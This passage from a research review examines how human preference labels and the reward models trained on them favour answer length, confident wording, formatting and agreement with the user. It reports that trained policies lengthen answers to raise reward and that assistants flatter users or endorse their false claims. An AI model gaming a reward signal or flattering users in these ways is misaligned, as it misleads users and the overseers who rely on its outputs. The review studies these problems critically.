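| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and sensible people could prefer either. The paper concludes that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than rater error.

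That conclusion is plausible for many of these pairs, but the method can't establish it for most of them. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so length can seem to explain a choice even when the rater clicked at random. Three of the researchers also labelled the same pairs independently and agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other). Having the same raters judge the pairs again would be more convincing, because a rater who likes short answers should choose the short one again.

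Disagreement is most likely to reflect opinion rather than error when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Such pairs make up 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. A slip or a misreading can still produce a strong preference, but it seems less likely to explain a strong preference than a slight one.

### Reward models on contested pairs

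If a pair splits raters evenly, the Bradley-Terry model should give its two answers the same score. The researchers trained several reward models to test this, including one that predicted HelpSteer2's averaged helpfulness ratings directly. That model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most called a tie. The difference was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on the strongly contested ones.

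This model was somewhat less decisive about contested pairs, but still much more decisive than an even split would justify. The researchers also tested whether a small score difference could identify strongly contested pairs. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This is partly because builders often combine the labels before training, which turns a three-to-one split into a simple win. But training on every individual label didn't fix the problem. A reward model still relies on features that winning answers usually have. If detailed answers win most of the time, it will favor the detailed answer about the necklace too, and a policy trained on its scores will serve people who like detail.

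The paper's alternative is a reward model that predicts an average and a spread for each answer. It picked the raters' preferred answer about as often as the ordinary models did, and scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at spotting contested pairs. A version that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is an improvement, but using it to remove contested pairs would still lead to many mistakes.

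### When both answers are acceptable

A split vote may also overstate how much people disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three AI answers as acceptable or not, without having to choose the best one. If the question is when Malaysia became independent, for example, one person might think of 1957, when Malaya did, and another of 1963, when the larger federation formed. Both could accept either answer, but a forced choice would record a disagreement.

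Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, and in 70% of judgments the participant accepted more than one answer. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers that most people support, many of which express a different cultural or practical viewpoint.

The 79% figure shows that participants found most answers good enough, but it would be about the same if their approvals had nothing to do with culture. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 81% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about a village proverb, all three accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an interpretation of the proverb as a gentle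 invitation rather than an insult.

When a reward model favours one answer in a contested pair from *Diverging Preferences*, the harm depends on how strongly people hold their preferences. If both sides would accept either answer, the model's choice reduces variety but leaves few people badly served. The harm is greater when people strongly prefer opposite answers.

### Scoring answers and choosing between them

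Raters can score answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, and the higher score then implies a preference. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two methods on 500 pairs. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 7, and a different thirteen chose the better answer or called a tie. They combined three people's labels for each method, and the two methods gave the same result on only 40.6% of pairs.

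Most of the mismatches involve ties. On 45% of pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, and on 14% the methods picked opposite winners. If a tie against a winner counts as half agreement, the two methods agree 63% of the time. By the same rule, Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth person's choice matched the combined choice of three others 62.7% of the time. Changing both the question and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person alone. Three people's combined labels should be steadier than one person's, so the question probably has some effect of its own, but the headline figure of 60% inconsistency overstates that effect.

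Dsouza and Kovatchev separated the two influences better, because the students who relabelled 720 pairs from Anthropic's data did both tasks on the same pairs at different times. A student's own scores and choices pointed to opposite winners on 12% of pairs. That is almost as often as two different students reached opposite verdicts, which happened on 19% of pairs when they chose a winner and on 14% when the researchers inferred the winner from their scores.

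The corresponding kappas give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is opinion. Kappa was 0.50 between a student's own scores and choices, and 0.40 between two students' choices. Agreement between two students was therefore 0.60 short of perfect, and a student's agreement with themselves was 0.50 short. Only the remaining 0.10 needs stable differences between people to explain it, which would make opinion about a sixth of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the students answered a different question the second time, which must explain some of their apparent inconsistency. The estimate also rests on a single group of students.

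Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether raters disagreed about the same items in both tasks. Only about a quarter of the highly disputed items overlapped, and they conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. But each item had only two raters, so one mistake can move an item into or out of the disputed group, and the overlap would be low even if some items were truly divisive.

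Whether people score responses or choose between them can also affect which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model. A company that both trains and evaluates with choices may therefore overestimate its progress.

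### Choosing between two bad answers

A choice between two replies also doesn't show whether either was good. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two replies, so the dataset treats the other as preferred. The researchers read about 4,200 of these preferred replies and judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. They judged another 44.5% unhelpful, for instance because the model produced nonsense or repeated the question, and the remaining 43.7% harmful.

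The researchers defined the categories themselves, and the definitions are strict. A reply that asks for more information counts as unhelpful, though it may be reasonable. The crowdworkers also followed their instructions. A mildly offensive reply can be less harmful than a very offensive one, and labelling it that way is accurate.

Some prompts gave raters little to judge. Chehbouni and colleagues found questions about violent crime alongside one about what the model would spell in alphabet soup, and nothing in the data marked the difference in severity. A rater who has to name the more harmful reply to a harmless question may well have no preference.

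For a reward model, the more common problem is that a comparison between nonsense and abuse teaches it only that nonsense is better. To learn that a clear refusal is better than both, it needs pairs that include one. Collecting more labels on the existing pairs would only make the ranking of nonsense above abuse more certain.

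## Experiments on raters: confidence, length and unnoticed swaps

Experiments can expose a bias that raters share, which repeated labels can't do. A researcher changes one feature of an answer, such as its tone or length, and measures how people's judgments change. If the answer is just as correct as before, any extra approval is a response to that feature.

Few experiments fully meet that condition. Those that come closest show that people trust confident wording and long explanations too much. The evidence that people also prefer such answers is weaker, because confident and longer answers are often better in other ways.

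### Errors that raters miss and errors they forgive

A factual error may not affect a preference label, either because the rater misses it or because the rater sees it and doesn't much mind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated both possibilities in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

In the first study, raters checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other raters, who never saw the list of errors, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The study collected 4,440 annotations.

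The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the text the user supplied lowered it much less. The regression pulls all the estimates towards zero, especially those for rare errors. Refusals were rarer than factual errors, so the true gap between the two may be larger.

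The raters may still have been right, since a refusal gives the user nothing, while a product description with one incorrect detail may still be useful. But first impressions also seem to affect which errors people report. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that answered a different request. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, though neither error depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters first decide whether a text is good and then judge its errors accordingly.

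The second study tested whether a confident tone has a similar effect. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions. One told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, and another to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Two more asked for simple or complex language, and some answers had no added instruction. The study collected 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. Separate groups of raters scored quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex the answers sounded. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

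The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Misreported user's text: raters | Misreported user's text: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
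| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Raters reported fewer factual errors as the tone became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The raters' figure was 57% of the researchers' for cautious answers and 9% for assertive ones. Some raters may not have looked facts up on Wikipedia or Google as instructed. But raters also missed most cases where an assertive answer misreported the user's own text, which they could have checked without leaving the page. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors they reported.

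Individual raters probably spotted more errors than these figures suggest. The researchers combined four raters' verdicts on each answer by majority, counting a tie as half an error. If each rater independently spotted an error 30% of the time, the combined verdict would record only about 22% of errors. Combining verdicts this way lowers all the raters' figures, but it doesn't explain why tone mattered so much.

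Correctness varied across the styles, so the comparison depends on the researchers' own checks. They knew what they were testing and could presumably recognize assertive answers, so they may have checked those more closely. Judging by their percentages, they checked only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between the researchers and the raters on assertive answers is too large to be explained that way.

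The cautious answers differed in length and content as well as tone. They tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. In one example, a user asked how to make sloe gin. The cautious model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater who marks that answer down does so because it is unhelpful, regardless of its tone.

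This also complicates the 0.68 correlation between assertiveness and overall quality (for complexity, it was 0.53). Raters may reward an assertive tone, or good answers may sound assertive because they are good. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this preliminary, because the models differed in many other ways. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and errors in current models' answers may be rarer and harder to spot.

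### Hedges and plain statements

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, isolated the effect of wording by leaving out the AI's answer. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, such as the capital of Palau, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants could rely on the AI or choose to look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after confident openings such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

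Plain openings such as "The answer is" did as well as the confident ones. Since participants saw no answers, correctness can't explain the result. People seem to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model's output can appear confident without any explicit statement of confidence.

It is sensible to trust hedged answers less if they are usually wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round game with feedback in which the AI sounded confident when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

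Another group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In those rounds, participants relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% were correct. The AI's wording matched its accuracy from then on, but participants still made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds. A third group, which had seen five hedged but correct answers instead, made the right decision in 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless participants, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary users.

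In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read an AI's complete answer to a question and estimated the probability that it was right. Each answer came in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths but did not differ in correctness. Across three experiments, 179 people each judged answers to 40 questions and saw only one version of each answer.

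People rated the AI's answers as more likely to be correct when it expressed more confidence. The experiment's main weakness is that the explanations changed along with the stated confidence. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together (the correct answer is their velocity). A long "not sure" version included the concern that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who noticed this would have a good reason to doubt the answer. The shortest versions avoid this problem because they give only the answer and the AI's stated confidence.

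Most participants knew too little to judge the answers by their content. When they overruled the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Raters who know the subject might rely less on wording.

Hedges can be useful even to people who can't check an answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an AI whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the judgments in which the two matched. Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in this subset.

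*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the system decided when to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct turns, and the effects were no longer statistically significant.

These experiments measured trust and reliance, so raters might still prefer an honest hedge when they compare two answers. But the format of preference labelling makes that difficult, because the value of hedges depends on whether they match the AI's accuracy over many answers, and a rater sees only two. If both are correct and only one is hedged, the hedged one looks worse.

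### Longer answers

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on length, because the AI's answer was the same in every version. For one of the models, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while versions with no explanation had about nine words. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least.

The extra text showed no sign of helping participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

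In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied length and accuracy separately to see how raters weigh one against the other. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 or 50 words, with different numbers of deliberate errors, and edited the results by hand. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

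Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, as did 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the paper calls experts. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which amount to Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. An answer with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
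| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. Crowdworkers therefore rated the long, wrong answers above the short, correct ones, by a margin that means the long answer would win about 58% of the time. Among experts, the errors lowered the rating by 270 points and halving the length lowered it by 133.

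Crowdworkers probably often clicked at random, since the kappa between them and experts was only 0.08. But random clicking would only narrow the gaps between the ratings, so something else must have made crowdworkers favor the longer answers.

A 50-word answer contains less information, so it is reasonable to prefer the longer of two correct answers. It is much harder to defend preferring an answer with three major errors to a shorter correct one. The experts' ratings are less certain, because they judged only 200 pairs and some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of them. Wu and Aji also tried asking for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgments but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

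Length also matters to experts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared AI answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. The researchers had told the model to write answers of excellent, good or intermediate quality, judged by qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. The lawyers chose the answer written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time.

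The higher-level answers also tended to be longer. For 300 comparisons, Yang and colleagues generated a new version of the weaker answer to reverse which of the two was longer, and lawyers who had taken part before judged the new pairs. The researchers estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance, assuming that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Applied to the overall figure, this implies that lawyers would choose the better answer about 56% of the time if both were equally long, and about 45% of the time if the weaker one were longer.

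Not all of this should be treated as bias. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work often covers unusual cases, which takes space. The longer version of a weaker answer may also have been better than the original, because "quality" here means the level the researchers asked the model for, and they didn't hold correctness fixed. But the lawyers took a median of under two minutes per comparison, and Yang and colleagues accept that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

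### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated belief even when it is false, but most recent experiments use personal conflicts or matters of opinion, which have no established correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, came closest to an outside standard in the first of their two experiments, which used four disputes from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. About 800 participants imagined being the poster and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

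Participants who read the supportive reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. The replies also differed in correctness, but this should have lowered the supportive reply's rating, because that reply was wrong by the forum's standard. However, forum users can be mistaken, and the study used only four disputes.

In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to the supportive AI rated its answers 0.46 points higher, a modest difference. Judging from the published margin of error, a randomly chosen participant with the supportive AI would give a higher rating than one with the other AI about 59% of the time. If preference labels followed the same pattern, 59% would correspond to a reward margin of just under 0.4.

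The comparison is also limited because Cheng and colleagues instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no independent verdict on the conflicts, so the disapproval may often have been undeserved. The result shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but leaves open whether they prefer flattery to a balanced reply.

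*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was an ordinary assistant with no such instructions. Two hundred people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard.

Participants rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary assistant. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary assistant was already quite agreeable. On a standard test, it endorsed users' stated views 72% of the time, while an even-handed model would do so about half the time.

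The objective version was also far more accurate when a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions in a separate test. It ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary assistant and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain call this contrast an accuracy-approval gap. However, participants never saw those questions, and the ones they did discuss had no right answer, so they can't have been choosing between accuracy and agreement. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have liked the objective version less because it sounded cold.

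*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) gives more direct evidence that people's liking for flattery has a limit. Participants rated replies to conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings generally rose as the replies became more supportive and peaked for those that affirmed the user but kept some balance. In most conditions, ratings fell once the replies became sycophantic, although the fall seemed smaller for some conflicts in close relationships.

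These experiments most plausibly show that people mark down criticism, even when it is deserved, but don't reward unlimited agreement. Preference labels from such people would teach a reward model to favor softer criticism. They would teach it to favor outright flattery only if raters failed to recognize the flattery. That may be common, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the supportive AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

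### Choices swapped without the rater noticing

People often don't know why they chose an answer, so asking raters for their reasons is not a reliable substitute for experiments like these. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 1977 study in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and they gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist.

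Wu tested whether raters of AI answers notice when the answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why it was better. For each participant, four of these pages instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not report the swap in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%. The technique comes from a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, in which people missed 87% of the swaps.

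Wu then used language models to sort the written reasons, and checked the results by hand:

- In 9% of cases, participants said that the answer was not the one they had chosen.
- In 34.5%, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen.
- In 21%, they gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer.
- In 35.5%, they wrote something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it".

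So in 42 of the 200 cases, participants clearly defended a choice they had never made, far fewer than the headline figure suggests. In one of these, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus appearing in the morning sky, but on the next page defended a different answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

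The reasons in these 42 cases can't have led to the choice, because they describe the answer the participant had rejected. This is good evidence that people can give a convincing reason without knowing why they chose an answer. A written explanation is therefore a weak check on a preference label.

The unnoticed swaps don't show that the original choices were random. The swap came after the choice, and nobody made the same choice twice. Someone could pick the Venus answer every time and still miss the swap, because noticing it requires remembering text that is no longer on the screen. Some of the pairs may also have been very similar, since Wu excluded only those with almost identical wording.

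Two of Wu's other results suggest that the choices contained some information. Participants agreed with Anthropic's existing labels 56.1% of the time, which is low but more than coin flips would be likely to produce over 1,000 choices. About a third of the written reasons still fitted the original choice, even though the page showed the other answer.

Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine people who had not objected to any of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed the swaps were a software fault, or not wanted to risk their payment.

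The 91% figure is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. In ordinary labelling, nobody swaps the answers, and the rater's choice is recorded before they explain it. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but the swap experiment can't show how many labels are wrong in practice. To measure how random the choices are, researchers need to ask people to make them again, as in the three-day test.

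## What preference data and reward models turn out to reward

Experiments on raters isolate one feature at a time, but they are small. Preference datasets contain many thousands of choices, so researchers can also check what the winning answers have in common. Longer, more formatted and more agreeable answers usually win more often than chance, though by modest margins. Reward models trained on those labels can rely heavily on the same features.

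### From choices to coefficients

The usual method is a regression. The researcher keeps the Bradley-Terry model but builds the score difference d from measured features of the two answers:

d = b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in formatting) + …

The regression finds the coefficients that best predict the recorded choices. A positive coefficient b means that answers with more of that feature win more often when the other measured features are equal.

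A positive coefficient on length doesn't necessarily mean that raters are biased toward longer answers. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the longer answer is the more accurate one in 60% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 60% of the time, even though length didn't influence the raters. A regression that included accuracy would give length a coefficient of zero. But researchers rarely have accuracy scores for thousands of answers, so their regressions usually omit accuracy and attribute its effect to length.

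A reward model can make the same mistake. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't influence raters. In the example above, scoring long answers higher predicts the labels well, but it stops being useful once the policy learns to write longer answers that are no more accurate.

### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length. They used three datasets, but raters had labelled only one of them, WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions. (The labels in the other two came from website upvotes and an automatic procedure.)

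In WebGPT's preference data, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. A reward model trained on the data correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out choices, about six points better than always picking the longer answer. Yet when it scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72.

The reward model relied on length more than the labels required. Singhal and colleagues added training pairs that ranked even a losing answer to the right question above a winning answer to a different question. The correlation with length fell to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%.

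Length seems to dominate the reward because it is easy to learn. For most training pairs, the reward model gave the two answers nearly equal rewards. When the rewards differed by a large margin, the longer answer usually got the higher one, including in most of the pairs the model ranked wrongly by such a margin. Random label errors probably make this worse, since subtle features take more clean examples to learn than obvious ones.

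The researchers then trained a policy against the reward model, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). To separate the effect of length from that of other features, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so features other than length explained about 2% of the gain. In the other two datasets, they explained 27% and 53%.

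The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers were of similar length before and after training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy kept the average answer at 120 tokens, which allows a fairer comparison. With that penalty, the gain was much smaller, and features other than length explained 15% of it.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward, so in this experiment the preference labels added almost nothing beyond length. The judges weren't just rewarding length, though, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time. These were small models from 2023, and a stronger reward model might learn more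 from the same labels.

The effect of length also shows up in public rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and a Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into a ranking. *Does style matter?* (2024), by the site's operator LMSYS, adds length and three kinds of formatting to the regression, so that each model's score estimates how it would do if both answers had the same style.

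Length had by far the largest style coefficient, at 0.249. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Adding length to a regression that included only formatting reduced the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Lists tend to appear in long answers, so much of their apparent appeal was due to length or something else associated with it.

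Controlling for style did not change the top-ranked model, but it shifted several others substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The correction may go too far, because a model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledges this possibility and proposes randomized trials.

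Later rankings control for more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the Chatbot Arena regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a separate ranking that also adjusts for loading time. Each added control has the same weakness as the original ones, since a positive tone, for example, may also go with better answers.

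The strength of these preferences varies between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how far labels favor particular traits, with zero meaning no preference. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general votes from Chatbot Arena. Politeness scored about 0.15 in MultiPref and PRISM and almost zero in the Chatbot Arena votes. In the data Bansal and colleagues collected, preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length, but all the answers came from one model with a low cap on length, which left less room for a preference for longer answers to appear.

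### What people say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they rewarded, using PRISM data from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about seven qualities. Helpfulness and factuality ranked highest, at about 89 out of 100. They then scored 29,347 answers, with up to four models answering each prompt.

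The regression compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one. Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had not mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, compared with 3.7 points for an answer one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5.

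People who said they cared more about a quality gave hardly any more weight to the text feature meant to capture it. This may be because the features were poor measures of the qualities. The one for factuality, for example, counted numbers and capitalized words. When the researchers instead measured each model's qualities by other participants' opinions of it, people did give higher scores to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about.

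Participants in PRISM also judged longer answers to be more factual. Some of this is probably bias, because people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations even when the AI's answer was the same. But the longer answers in PRISM may also have contained more facts.

People differed in how strongly they preferred longer answers, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight. The average weight was 0.23 on a standardized scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal, and the other 91% prefer the longer one. Recruiting more raters like these would therefore only confirm the preference for length.

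### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

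A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

This shows that answers agreeing with the user are preferred, but not that this holds even when the user is wrong. Users are often right, and an answer that agrees with a correct statement should be preferred. GPT-4's truthfulness labels should account for some of this, but only where those labels were correct.

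In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to score how far each answer agreed with it, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The table shows how preferred answers compared with rejected ones. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs with equal scores.

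| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and say it occurs mostly where agreement is often appropriate. The average is modest, but the second claim fits Anthropic's data much better than Chatbot Arena's.

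Raters' preference for agreement can be measured as the share of preferred answers that agree with the user more than the rejected answer does, minus the share that agree less. In Anthropic's data, this gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2 points). In Community Alignment, raters slightly favored disagreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

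A reward model can learn to favor agreement with the user even if raters prefer agreement only when the user is right. If users are right in most of the training conversations, agreement predicts the labels well, and the reward model may also score it highly when the user is wrong. More labels from the same mix of conversations would strengthen this tendency. Labels from conversations in which the user is mistaken could weaken it, provided that raters notice the mistake.

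### Features nobody thought to measure

These regressions can only test features that a researcher chose in advance. Movva and colleagues automated the search for features. They turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each pair's difference using about four of 32 features. A language model named each feature from examples, and another checked whether the name fitted other pairs. A regression then estimated how each feature changed the win rate when length was equal.

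The researchers applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
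| Anthropic's data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps over changes in mindset | +17 points |

Some of these preferences conflict. Chatbot Arena voters voted against refusals, often choosing unsafe answers instead, while Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred responses that refused to help with violence or crime. If a company mixes the two datasets, the result is a compromise that matches neither group's preferences.

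A reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes picked the safe answer on 8.9% of items in a safety test, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed a dislike of refusals raised this to 46.2% without lowering scores on other subjects. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers.

The result for sustainability is probably a side effect of how the dataset's builders made the answers. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to the environment is unlikely to explain it. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could easily learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when it is relevant.

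Most Community Alignment raters preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Raters' preferences varied more on this formatting choice than on any other feature.

### Confident errors and admitted ignorance

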